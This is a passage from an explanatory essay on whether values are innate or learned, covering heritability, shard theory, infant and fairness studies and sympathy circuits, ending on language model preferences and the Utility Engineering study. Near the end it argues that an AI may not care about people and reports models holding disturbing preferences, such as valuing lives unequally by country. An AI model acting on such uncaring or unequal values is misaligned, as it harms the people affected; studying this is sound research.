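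Biology may still play a part. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* argues that a preference can vary with exposure to Western culture and still have a shared biological basis. *Culture influences conscious appraisal* reports that culture affects what people consciously think of rough intervals but not their automatic aversion to them. McDermott and colleagues suggest that biology may determine which differences between chords people can hear, and so could make some musical preferences easier to learn than others.

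### What agreement and disagreement can prove

There is fairly good evidence that people learn to prefer consonance, but agreement between cultures doesn't show that preferences about smells are innate, as Arshamian and colleagues acknowledge. Ripe fruit is sweet everywhere, so children in every society could learn to like its smell.

Differences in people's preferences don't rule out innateness either. Two groups of genetically identical rats could differ in their liking for salty water just because one was short of sodium. People can also learn to accept something they innately dislike, as babies do with bitter formula.

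An unlearned preference can also disappear without some ordinary experience, as happened when Gottlieb's muted ducklings lost their preference for their own species' call. The Tsimane' could in principle have been born with a preference for consonance that faded because they never heard harmony. Earlier studies reported such a preference in Western infants, but those infants may already have heard a lot of Western music.

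Differences between individuals can be innate too. People have different genes for smell receptors, so part of the 54 percent in Arshamian's study may come from genes rather than experience.

### Patience, risk and generosity in 76 countries

Surveys can compare far more people than experiments with pens and headphones can. In 2012, the economist Armin Falk and colleagues added questions known as the Global Preferences Survey to an international Gallup poll. More than 80,000 people in 76 countries answered them.

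To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between an imaginary payment today and a larger one in twelve months. They repeated the question with different amounts until they had narrowed down how much extra would make the person wait. They measured risk-taking with a similar series of questions, offering a choice between a certain payment and an even chance of a larger one. To measure altruism, they asked, among other things, how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros people would give to charity. The researchers had chosen the questions by testing which ones best predicted choices involving real money.

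| Preference or belief | Share of the variation that lies between countries |
|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% |
| Returning favours | 12.0% |
| Taking risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% |
| Punishing unfairness or taking revenge | 7.0% |

Countries still differ, and about 80 percent of the comparisons between pairs of countries were statistically significant, partly because a typical country had a thousand participants, enough to detect fairly small differences. Average patience was highest in the region made up of the United States, Canada and Australia and lowest in South America, a gap of 0.94 standard deviations. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the most patient region would be more patient than a random South American only about three times in four.

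Careless or inconsistent answers would exaggerate the differences within countries. Falk and colleagues calculate that even if people's answers were very unreliable, the true share of variation between countries would be about three times the figure in the table, and they are confident it is below half.

Most of the variation therefore seems to lie within countries, but that doesn't mean it comes from genes. People in the same country can also differ in religion, schooling, income and upbringing. To find out how much of the variation is associated with genetic differences, researchers need to compare people whose genetic similarity is known.

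### How twin studies estimate heritability

Identical twins have essentially the same genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes may be the reason.

The simplest method divides the variation in a trait into three parts. h² is heritability, c² is the effect of the environment that twins share, and the rest is everything that makes even identical twins differ, including measurement error. If r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then

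r_MZ = h² + c²

r_DZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves ½h², so

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

The remaining similarity between identical twins gives c² = r_MZ − h². In the following made-up cases, identical twins are always equally alike:

| r_MZ | r_DZ | Heritability (h²) | Shared environment (c²) | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
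| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A correlation of 0.60 between identical twins could thus come entirely from genes, entirely from their home, or from both.

The method assumes that parents, teachers and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, and this raises r_MZ from 0.55 to 0.60 in the middle case, the formula doubles the 0.05 error and gives a heritability of 0.40 when the true value is 0.30.

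Another assumption can make the estimate too low. People often choose partners with similar politics, and if political attitudes are partly genetic, these couples' fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes. If they share 60 percent, the difference between the two correlations is 0.4 × h², which would make the heritability in the middle case 0.50.

### A preference that everyone has

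Heritability is a ratio. If V_G is the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences and V_E is the rest, then

h² = V_G / (V_G + V_E)

Suppose every human has the same genes for liking sweetness, and people differ in how much they like it only because some have had a bad cold or eaten too much cake. The genetic variance, V_G, would be 0, and so would heritability, even though the liking was entirely innate. If everyone liked sweetness to the same degree, heritability would be undefined because there would be no variation.

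A trait can also be heritable without being innate. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who criticised Turner's argument, helped run a 2012 twin study of talking and texting on mobile phones. Nobody is born with a preference for texting, but genetic differences can affect how much people use their phones, perhaps by making some people more sociable.

Changing the environment can change heritability even if the genes stay the same. If genetic variance (V_G) and environmental variance (V_E) are both 1, heritability is 50 percent. If better schools or a common diet reduce V_E to 0.25, heritability rises to 80 percent. A heritability of 50 percent therefore doesn't mean that half of anyone's patience or faith comes from their genes.

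### Values, politics and age

In 2015, Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of almost 18,000 physical and psychological traits. *Missing compared to what?* reports that they estimated an average heritability of 0.49 and an average effect of shared environment of 0.17. They considered the data inconsistent with a substantial influence from shared environment, but 0.17 is about a third of the heritability estimate. Estimates also depend on the method used. For cognitive traits, the simple formula gives a heritability of 0.55 and a more elaborate model gives 0.47.

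Miller's 2022 critique collects findings more closely related to human values. It reports that many preferences and attitudes, including political, religious and moral ones, are mildly to moderately heritable, and that the shared home often has little effect on them. It puts the heritability of the main personality traits at about 40 percent. Miller counts these trait findings as evidence about values too, since extraverts, for example, value company more than other people do.

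*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's wish to leave a legacy, explains that the home siblings share usually has only a modest effect on their adult traits compared with genes, but mentions attitudes among the possible exceptions. Genes can't specify the content of many political views, because today's parties are too recent for evolution to have shaped views about them. At most, genes can make some people more ready than others to adopt the views they encounter.

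The heritability of some traits rises with age, even though experience has had more time to act. Miller cites estimates that the heritability of intelligence is about 20 percent in infancy and 80 percent in adulthood. The heritability of helpful behaviour also rises between the ages of two and seven. One likely reason is that older children and adults have more control over their surroundings. A child who enjoys reading slightly more than others may choose more books, get better at reading and come to enjoy it much more. The heritability of personality, however, seems to fall slightly with age.

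Genome-wide studies search DNA directly for small genetic differences that are more common in people with a certain trait. Researchers then add up the effects of many of these differences to give each person a polygenic score. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) tested whether a polygenic score for neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, was related to people's values.

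Zacharopoulos and colleagues used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's model, which arranges values in a circle. Compatible values, such as security and tradition, are close together, and conflicting ones are on opposite sides. If a genetic score is positively correlated with one value, its correlation with the others should weaken around the circle, become negative on the far side and then rise again. They found this wave-like pattern, so genetic differences related to neuroticism seem to be correlated with a person's whole set of priorities, not just a single value.

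A polygenic score can still pick up effects of the environment. Suppose a genetic variant is more common among religious parents, who take their children to church. The children inherit both the variant and the habit, so the variant will predict their churchgoing even if it has no effect on them. Within-family studies reduce this problem by comparing siblings, who go to the same church but each inherit one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. If siblings with the variant are no more religious than those without it, the variant probably predicted churchgoing because of the homes the children grew up in. Such comparisons considerably weaken genetic predictions of how long people stay in school, which is a reason to be cautious about genetic predictions of values too.

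### Juice and the shard theory of values

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people acquire values. It builds on Turner's argument that genes can't directly access learned concepts. According to the theory, genes provide some crude reward circuits, and most of the brain starts out with random local connections. Rewards then strengthen decision-making habits that apply in particular situations. Pope and Turner call these habits shards and hold that human values consist of them.

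Their main example is a baby who learns to want juice:

1. The baby happens to grab a pouch and taste the juice. A built-in circuit responds to the sugar with a reward.
2. The reward strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before it, such as reaching for a pouch in plain sight.
3. As the baby learns more about the world, the habit applies in more situations. The baby might turn around to get a pouch that it remembers is behind it.
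4. Eventually the juice shard favours any plan that the child expects to lead to juice. Other shards favour other plans, such as staying near a parent, and the child's choice depends on how strongly each is active.

The child ends up wanting juice, not the reward signal that created the want. In this respect, a shard resembles the stored values that kept overtrained rats pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. One reviewer of the theory complained that most of its true claims were already in the research literature, and that its new vocabulary made the earlier research harder to find.

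Miller objected that shard theory is close to a "blank slate" theory of human nature. He accepted that it includes some innate rewards, but pointed out that even the strictest behaviourists accepted that sugar is rewarding. On his reading, under the theory everyone has the same few simple innate rewards, and all differences in values come from family, culture and experience. If so, values should be only slightly heritable, and genes should matter less as people get older. Genes should also have little effect on preferences that emerge late, such as those about sex, voting or raising children. Miller argued that behaviour genetics contradicts all three predictions.

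This reading surprised Pope. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. He described shard theory as a claim about how genes influence values, and said it would rule out only extreme genetic determinism.

Steven Byrnes finds twin studies convincing and also believes that the cortex learns its content from scratch. He explained that both could be true if people have genetically different reward functions. He imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarianism, but who never hears an argument for it during her sheltered childhood. When she encounters such arguments as an adult, they appeal to her. Heritability would then rise with age because people need time to find the ideas and ways of living that suit their rewards. Byrnes also believes that innate rewards change as the body develops, for instance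 when sex drive increases at puberty, so genes can have new effects long after birth.

The learning rule from the juice example shows how a small genetic difference could have this effect. Suppose juice gives one child a reward of 1 and another child a reward of 0.5, while playing with a ball gives both 0.7. After enough experience, the first child's learned value for juice will be close to 1, so that child will choose the juice, while the second will choose the ball. Identical twins would have the same rewards and usually make the same choice, whereas fraternal twins would differ more often. A twin study would therefore find that the preference for juice over balls was heritable, although no gene referred to either.

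Genes could also affect how people learn. In the juice example, the picture of the carton gained much less value from the same number of sips when the learning rate was lower. Jacob Cannell points out that AI systems that learn from both curiosity and other rewards have many such settings, including the weight given to curiosity. He suggests that people's brains vary in similar ways. Turner makes a similar argument about mathematical ability, which he expects to be heritable even though evolution probably never built in any mathematics.

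These replies show that heritability doesn't refute shard theory, but they explain little about particular values. Byrnes calls it an important open question what sort of reward function would make someone sympathetic to authoritarianism. The wave-like pattern that Zacharopoulos and colleagues found is only weak evidence that genes act through general tendencies. A gene that changed one reward could affect many values at once, which would fit the pattern, but genes often affect many traits anyway.

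Miller's broader complaint doesn't depend on heritability. He worries that once people call a preference learned, they stop asking what problem it solved for our ancestors, which is the question evolutionary psychologists start with. For example, he thinks calling jealousy learned hid the differences between jealousy over sex and jealousy over resources or affection. This is the reverse of Lehrman's objection to the word "innate", and both are fair warnings. The rhesus monkeys' fear of snakes, for instance, is learned but still needs an evolutionary explanation.

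Byrnes partly agrees with Miller about the innate rewards. He considers them intricate, while Pope and Turner call them crude. He guesses that describing the rewards would take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. Twin studies can't determine how intricate the rewards are, because any reward circuit that is genetically the same in everyone adds nothing to heritability.

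## Are sympathy, fairness and the wish for approval innate?

If the innate rewards are as intricate as Steven Byrnes thinks, some of them probably concern other people. A child whose only built-in rewards were food, warmth and touch could learn to be nice to whoever provided them, but would have little reason to mind when a stranger got hurt. Most people do mind, and they also resent unfair treatment and want others to think well of them. Psychologists have looked for early signs of these feelings in babies and compared how they develop in children from different societies.

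### The climber on the hill

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* that babies prefer characters who help others. They showed 6- and 10-month-olds a wooden shape with eyes that tried to climb a hill and kept slipping back. In one scene, a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and in another, a third shape pushed it down from above. An experimenter then offered the babies the helper and the hinderer, and 26 of the 28 babies reached for the helper. When the shapes pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill instead, the babies showed no preference between them.

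Neither shape had done anything to the babies, so the babies seemed to be judging how the shapes treated someone else. Hamlin and colleagues suggested that this ability is unlearned and might be a foundation for morality.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012) proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association*. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top of the hill, so babies might have liked the helper because they connected it with the fun of the bouncing. When Scarf's group made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that babies might not have understood that Scarf's climber wanted to reach the top, because its eyes did not stay fixed there.

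### A thousand babies in 37 laboratories

Other laboratories repeated the experiment with mixed results, and most had tested only a few dozen babies. The ManyBabies consortium, which runs the same infant study in many laboratories at once, therefore tried a much larger version. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies and could include 567 of them in the analysis. The babies, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, watched standardised videos instead of a live show and then chose between the two characters.

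Of the babies who had seen the climber, 49.3 percent chose the helper. Of those who had seen a lifeless object on the hill, 55.9 percent chose the character that pushed it up. The two figures did not differ reliably from chance or from each other. With so many babies, this result would be practically impossible if the true preference were anywhere near 26 in 28.

Michael Frank, one of the study's co-authors, discusses possible explanations for the difference in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024). The original result may have been a false positive, or something else in the show may have produced it. The new videos may also have been unsuitable, for example because they moved too fast. Frank counts the videos as a sample of one, since all thousand babies saw the same ones. In an earlier ManyBabies project, the choice of method considerably changed the size of the effect. Frank thinks poor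 measurement or careless testing is less likely, and wants to keep both main explanations open.

He also admits that the second explanation isn't very comforting, because many experts on infants, including Hamlin, had worked together to design a film that would bring out the preference. If the preference exists and they still failed, researchers don't know how to bring it out reliably.

Hamlin helped run the replication and is one of its authors, and Frank praises her for seeing it through even though it calls some of her own work into question. According to It's Innate's *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), she has since had trouble reproducing other classic infant findings in the laboratory, though not online. She also co-wrote McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues' *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a review of ten years of ManyBabies projects. It concludes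 that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone can't fix the methods' limitations.

The hill experiment is therefore no longer good evidence that babies under a year old prefer helpers. They may still have the preference and show it in another task, but anyone who claims it is innate now needs different evidence.

### Five-day-olds watching grey balls

Hamlin and three Italian colleagues soon offered some. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (Geraci, Surian and colleagues, 2025), they tested newborns about five days old at a hospital in Catania. Each baby saw two short films looping side by side for a minute, and the researchers measured how long it looked at each. The characters were plain grey balls without faces.

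In one experiment, newborns watched a ball either approach another ball or start towards it and then back away. In the next, a ball seemed to try to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top or the bottom. As a control, other newborns saw the same movements directed at a ball that never moved by itself. The researchers repeated the slope experiment with new babies.

| Films | Friendly film (seconds) | Unfriendly film (seconds) |
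|---|---|---|
| Approaching or avoiding another ball | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Helping or hindering on the slope | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| The same, with a lifeless ball | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| Helping or hindering, repeated | 45.2 | 28.2 |

In each of the three experiments with two active balls, 14 of the 18 five-day-olds looked longer at the friendly film. If the result is right, learning is a poor explanation for it, because babies that young have hardly had a chance to see anyone help anyone, and such sights, unlike sounds and flavours, can't reach them in the womb.

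However, 18 babies is a small group, and the original hill experiment also began with a strong result from a small sample. In the first slope experiment, the babies preferred the helping film only during the first of two minutes. The repetition had no lifeless-ball control, because Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns. The researchers registered their plan for the repetition in advance, which makes it more convincing, but another laboratory still needs to repeat the experiment.

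It is also uncertain what the newborns noticed. In the helping film, the first ball struggles upwards and then continues upwards with the second ball behind it. In the hindering film, it struggles upwards but ends up going down. A baby that just liked to see things move in agreement would look longer at the helping film. Geraci and colleagues accept that the preference could be social without being moral, and suggest that the visual system itself might pick out such patterns. As with faces, looking longer at something doesn't show that a baby likes it.

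Experiments with chicks can rule out visual experience as an explanation. Geraci and colleagues cite a study in which female chicks that had seen nothing relevant before seemed to avoid an aggressor more than its victim. Human newborns get more distressed when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear a recording of their own cry. That could be the beginning of sympathy, or only a reflex set off by an unpleasant sound.

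According to *Young Children's Conceptualisations of Kindness*, babies begin to share food and toys from about eight months, pick up things that others can't reach between 12 and 18 months, and comfort people in distress from around 18 months. They do this without a reward, and sometimes interrupt a game to help. By the time they help or comfort others, they have spent a year or more with people who feed, comfort and praise them, so their kindness could be partly learned.

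### One sweet or four

Fairness develops late enough that researchers can test it with a game. *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (Blake et al., 2015) studied 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Each pair sat face to face, and an experimenter put out sweets for each child. One child could accept or reject the division, and if that child rejected it, neither got anything.

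Sometimes the child who decided would get one sweet and the other child four. A child who rejected this offer gave up one sweet and stopped the other child from getting more. Sometimes the division was reversed, so a child who objected to the inequality had to give up four sweets.

In all seven societies, children came to reject offers that gave them less than the other child, usually by middle childhood. Children in only three of the societies, Canada, the United States and Uganda, also came to reject offers that gave them more, and they did so at a later age. Resentment of getting less therefore seems to develop reliably across quite different upbringings, while discomfort at getting more depends more on where a child grows up.

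The resentment need not be innate. Children everywhere compete for food, toys and attention, and could learn that they benefit from objecting when somebody else gets more. The resentment may also be envy rather than a concern for fairness, since a child who was only envious would make the same choice.

The other result also has more than one possible interpretation. Rejecting four sweets makes the two children equal, but it also takes away the other child's only sweet, so a generous child might accept. The children in India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal may therefore care about others as much as the Canadians do, and differ only in whether they think wasting sweets is a good way to show it. But the game does suggest that a rule such as "nobody should get more, including me" doesn't develop by itself in every child.

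### What sixty societies call good

Adults' moral rules seem to agree more than the children's choices did. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If so, people everywhere should approve of behaviour that solves them. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested this in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* by searching ethnographers' descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour:

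- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed things fairly
- respecting what others already possess

Of the 962 passages containing a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire a man for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

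Critics object that the method favoured the theory. The researchers looked only for seven cooperative behaviours, so they could not discover how much of morality, such as rules about food, purity or the gods, has nothing to do with cooperation. This is a serious problem for the claim that morality *is* cooperation, but not for the narrower finding that people almost everywhere approve of these seven behaviours. The records also didn't mention every behaviour in every society. Such gaps are to be expected in ethnographers' notes, but they aren't evidence of approval.

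The list also contains less kindness than it might seem to. Bravery often means fighting neighbouring groups, and deference to superiors can keep an unjust ruler in power. Many societies have praised all seven and still treated outsiders terribly.

The agreement also doesn't show that the rules are innate. A group whose members steal from each other and abandon their relatives will have trouble surviving, so societies could learn similar rules from experience. We still need an explanation of why individuals care about other people at all, and Byrnes has proposed a mechanism.

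### A brief echo of someone else's feelings

Suppose Zoe walks into the room looking upset. Nothing in my genes refers to Zoe, and a hardwired circuit can't understand why she is upset. But it doesn't need to. The hypothalamus and brainstem already use signals for my own pain, pleasure and excitement, so they could react to Zoe's feelings if her feelings arrived in the same form. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests how this might happen:

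1. **A signal that someone is there.** Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, touch or the way people walk. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of one's own species. Thought Assessors, the learned predictors from the spider example, let the signal come on when I merely think of someone.
2. **A gap in attention to my own body.** For a fraction of a second, the signal makes the cortex stop attending to how my body feels. My attention has moved to Zoe, so the part of the cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits her, in this case distress.
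3. **A reading of the echo.** One predictor has learned, from my own experience, which patterns in the cortex go with my being distressed. It now responds to the pattern that Zoe has caused. Because the "someone is there" signal is on, the circuit treats the result as her distress and not mine.
4. **A reward or penalty.** The circuit makes the echo pleasant or unpleasant for me, depending on whether it currently counts Zoe as a friend or an enemy.

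The third step depends on what the predictor learned from. If Zoe is a bullying boss, seeing her will stress me even when she is in a good mood, so Byrnes proposes two separate predictors. One learns from what I see and predicts that a meeting with Zoe will be stressful. The other learns only while I am attending to my own body, so it learns nothing specific to Zoe and can respond to how she seems to feel.

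Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple version of the last step would be

reward = a × f × e

Here e is the other person's apparent pleasure, and is negative if they are suffering. f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Byrnes also includes a factor for how much is at stake in dealing with this person, shown by a momentary jump in physiological arousal, and I have called it a. With made-up numbers:

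| Event | a | f | e | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly neighbour gets good news | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A friendly boss gets good news | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A friendly neighbour is in pain | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A hated rival is in pain | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| A hated rival wins a prize | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Compassion and spite thus come from the same circuit with the sign of f reversed. Byrnes attributes f mostly to other instincts that he hasn't worked out, but experience could also affect it. Someone who gives me food when I am hungry will acquire a positive value, just as the juice carton did, and that could move them towards "friend".

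Rats seem to have something similar. Byrnes cites one experiment in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and a second in which they freed trapped rats, but only ones they were friendly with. He doesn't count either as proof of an echo, because rats might squeak in a particular way when happy, and other rats might simply find that squeak rewarding. He also found no evidence that rats go out of their way to spite rats they hate.

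Newborns who cry when others cry are a doubtful example of sympathy. If Byrnes is right, the crying more likely comes from a crude detector for the sound, because echoing another person's feeling depends on a cortex that has already learned to represent feelings, and a newborn has had little time to learn this.

### How compassion could turn into a wish for approval

The wish to be liked might seem to need its own circuit, separate from the one for sympathy. Wanting Zoe to be happy is different from wanting her to be happy with me, and the sympathy circuit has no separate input for what Zoe is thinking about.

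Byrnes thinks the same circuit is enough to produce the wish for approval. It fires most strongly when someone makes eye contact with me, turns to face me or says "hey", and at those moments that person is thinking about me. If they look pleased just then, they are usually pleased with something about me, and I get the reward. After many such moments I learn to want people to think well of me, although nothing in the circuit refers to their opinion.

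This would explain why some people's approval matters so much more to us than other people's. Byrnes now thinks that how much we want someone's approval depends on how much seems to be at stake, so a boss's praise can be exciting even if we only mildly like the boss. He used to think that we want to be liked by the people we like. His nine-year-old son longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

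It could also explain why some people have much more compassion than desire for approval, or the reverse. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will get the reward mostly when others are thinking about them. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people are nearly the opposite. They may react strongly to people in the background but avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming, and so have ordinary compassion but less desire for approval. He also predicts that extraverts and thrill-seekers, if they are generally harder to arouse, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this.

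A similar circuit that responds to other people's fear or submission could produce a wish to be feared. Byrnes points out that this circuit might wrongly reward me for seeing my friend submit to a bully who was threatening us both, so he suggests that it switches off when I am afraid too.

Byrnes feels "pretty good" about the echo, but describes the circuits for compassion, spite, approval and being feared as "much more new and speculative" and "oversimplified at best". He doesn't know where the "someone is there" signal is, but guesses that it is in the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating the brain's innate face detector and testing each place the detector connects to.

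The circuit doesn't yet include fairness, but it might help explain the results with the sweets. A child who sees a rival about to enjoy four sweets would find that unpleasant, and might give up one sweet to prevent it. A child who gives up four sweets is more likely to want to look fair to the other child or to the adult running the game. If children everywhere want approval but societies approve of different things, the willingness to give up four sweets should vary between societies. Blake and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although they did not test this explanation.

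### Was kindness an accident?

If sympathy depends on a circuit like this one, other intelligent creatures might easily have evolved without it. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with the fact that people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe. In their account, our ancestors needed to predict which companions were friends and which would soon betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain and could use it as a model. This simulation was not fully separated from the ancestor's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little.

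Evolution could have produced cooperation without general goodwill. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. Such aliens might have an exact instinct for kinship, caring about one relative at 50 percent and another at 12.5 percent, and make alliances with everyone else by explicit agreement. In humans, by contrast, feelings for friends, lovers and family blurred together into a feeling that can extend to anyone.

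Yudkowsky and Soares think accidents of culture also contributed to human concern for outsiders. They think the belief that God made all people, and that all are equal before God, played an important part in ending most slavery. That belief may have spread partly because it made Christians send missionaries abroad. Yudkowsky and Soares would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders like us. They think an AI is even less likely to care, because it doesn't begin with a humanlike brain that it could use as a model of people.

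The opposing view is that creatures who depend on each other tend to become kind. Michael Tomasello and colleagues offer perhaps the strongest version for humans, the interdependence hypothesis, in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012). They propose that early humans came to rely on foraging together, so they had a stake in their partners' health, and those known as bad partners went hungry. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended this concern to their whole group and enforced it with shared norms.

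A simple inequality shows how dependence could make helping worthwhile. Suppose help costs me c and brings my partner a benefit b, and that a share s of whatever benefits my partner eventually comes back to me. Helping then pays if

s × b > c

If c is 1, b is 10 and my only hunting partner is in trouble, s might be 0.3, and helping would be worth 3 to me. If I could easily find another partner, s might be 0.03, and helping would be worth only 0.3.

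This explains why people help each other but not why they care about each other, since a partner who calculated their own advantage would also help whenever they stood to gain. Defenders of the second view can answer that people are good at noticing who is calculating. A partner who might leave as soon as they stop benefiting is less attractive than one who cares, and actually caring may be easier than faking it. People with almost no concern for others are also a small minority, which supports the second view, because natural selection should have made them common if they generally had more children.

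A creature could also be trustworthy without caring about others, if it had a reputation for keeping promises or a mind that others could read well enough to check its intentions. Creatures that do come to care could still differ in many ways, such as how long their patience lasts, whom they count as a partner and what they do to cheats.

The animal evidence fits neither view neatly. Helping among rats suggests that helping doesn't require a primate's brain. *Tonkean macaques do not prefer the helper or the hinderer* reviews experiments on whether animals favour generous individuals. Chimpanzees, orangutans and horses preferred a generous human to a selfish one, cats had no preference, and results for dogs are mixed. Orangutans live mostly alone, whereas Tonkean macaques are sociable monkeys but had no preference in a version of the hill experiment. If needing companions reliably made animals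 care who is helpful, we would expect the macaques to show a preference rather than the orangutans. But choosing a generous partner isn't the same as being kind, and after the ManyBabies result, a failure to show a preference in the hill experiment is weak evidence about any species.

The human evidence on cooperation within groups supports the second view. Curry and colleagues found only favourable judgements of helping relatives and returning favours, and toddlers help without being asked. But all humans share the same ancestors and the same kind of brain, so agreement among them can't show what a different kind of brain would have come to value. Concern that extends beyond one's own group, or that requires the more fortunate child to give up four sweets, varies with time and place, which fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view better.

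The example of slavery is less convincing, since Christian societies ran a huge slave trade for centuries. The idea of caring for everyone also arose elsewhere. Centuries before Christianity, the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial care and Buddhists taught compassion for all living things. This is evidence against the idea being an accident of culture, but weaker evidence against it being an accident of biology, since all these people had human brains.

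The learning rule poses a problem for the idea that sympathy is a biological accident. If imagining Zoe's pain makes my brain predict pain for me, the prediction is wrong every time, because my own toe is fine. With a learning rate of 0.2, each error would remove a fifth of the reaction, leaving only about 11 percent after ten errors. If sympathy were just a leak between imagining and feeling, it should therefore disappear early in childhood. In Byrnes's account, it survives because the predictor stops learning during the echo. If he is right, sympathy needs a mechanism to keep it from being unlearned, and natural selection probably kept that mechanism because it was useful. Sympathy would then be less of an accident than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but a mind without the mechanism could live among others and learn a great deal about their feelings without coming to share them.

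The two views also differ less about AI than about aliens. According to the interdependence hypothesis, concern for others grows out of needing them. An AI that could easily replace the people it works with would have a very small stake in their welfare (s), so by this argument it would have little reason to become kind.

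## Do language models acquire human preferences, and do different models acquire the same ones?

Even an AI that doesn't need people might pick up some of their preferences from their writing. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict text. It has no body and inherits no drives, so any preferences it has must come from training. Calling them preferences doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

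### Learning from text, then from ratings

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's connections to make the actual next word more likely. Nothing at this stage rewards the model for getting sugar or company. But people's wants explain much of what they write, so a network that represents those wants will make better predictions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what both of them want.

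In post-training, developers turn this predictor into an assistant. People rate its answers, or another model rates them against written principles, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating plays the same role as r in the juice example, but it comes from a rater instead of a circuit in the learner.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When someone asked a Claude model why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Claude has never had sugar as a reward, but it had learned from people how to write about craving it. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this theory explains.

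### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

To measure preferences, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes for *Utility Engineering*, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 percent, or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some pairs and concentrated on those that were hardest to predict.

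They then placed the outcomes on a single scale of utility, meaning how strongly the model favours each one. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes are 1 apart on the scale and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time. If they are 2 apart, it should do so about 98 percent of the time.

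A computer can fit such a scale to any set of answers, so the researchers checked whether it predicted choices they had left out of the fitting. It did so better for more capable models. The researchers also looked for cycles, where a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form cycles. Fewer than 1 percent did in the largest models. The most capable models also tended to follow the scale when they could answer freely. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the one highest on the scale more than 60 percent of the time.

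*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four sets of outcomes. The scales predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent in every case.

Mazeika and colleagues found some of the preferences disturbing. To compare the value of lives in different countries, they asked about different numbers of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

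U(N) = a ln N + b

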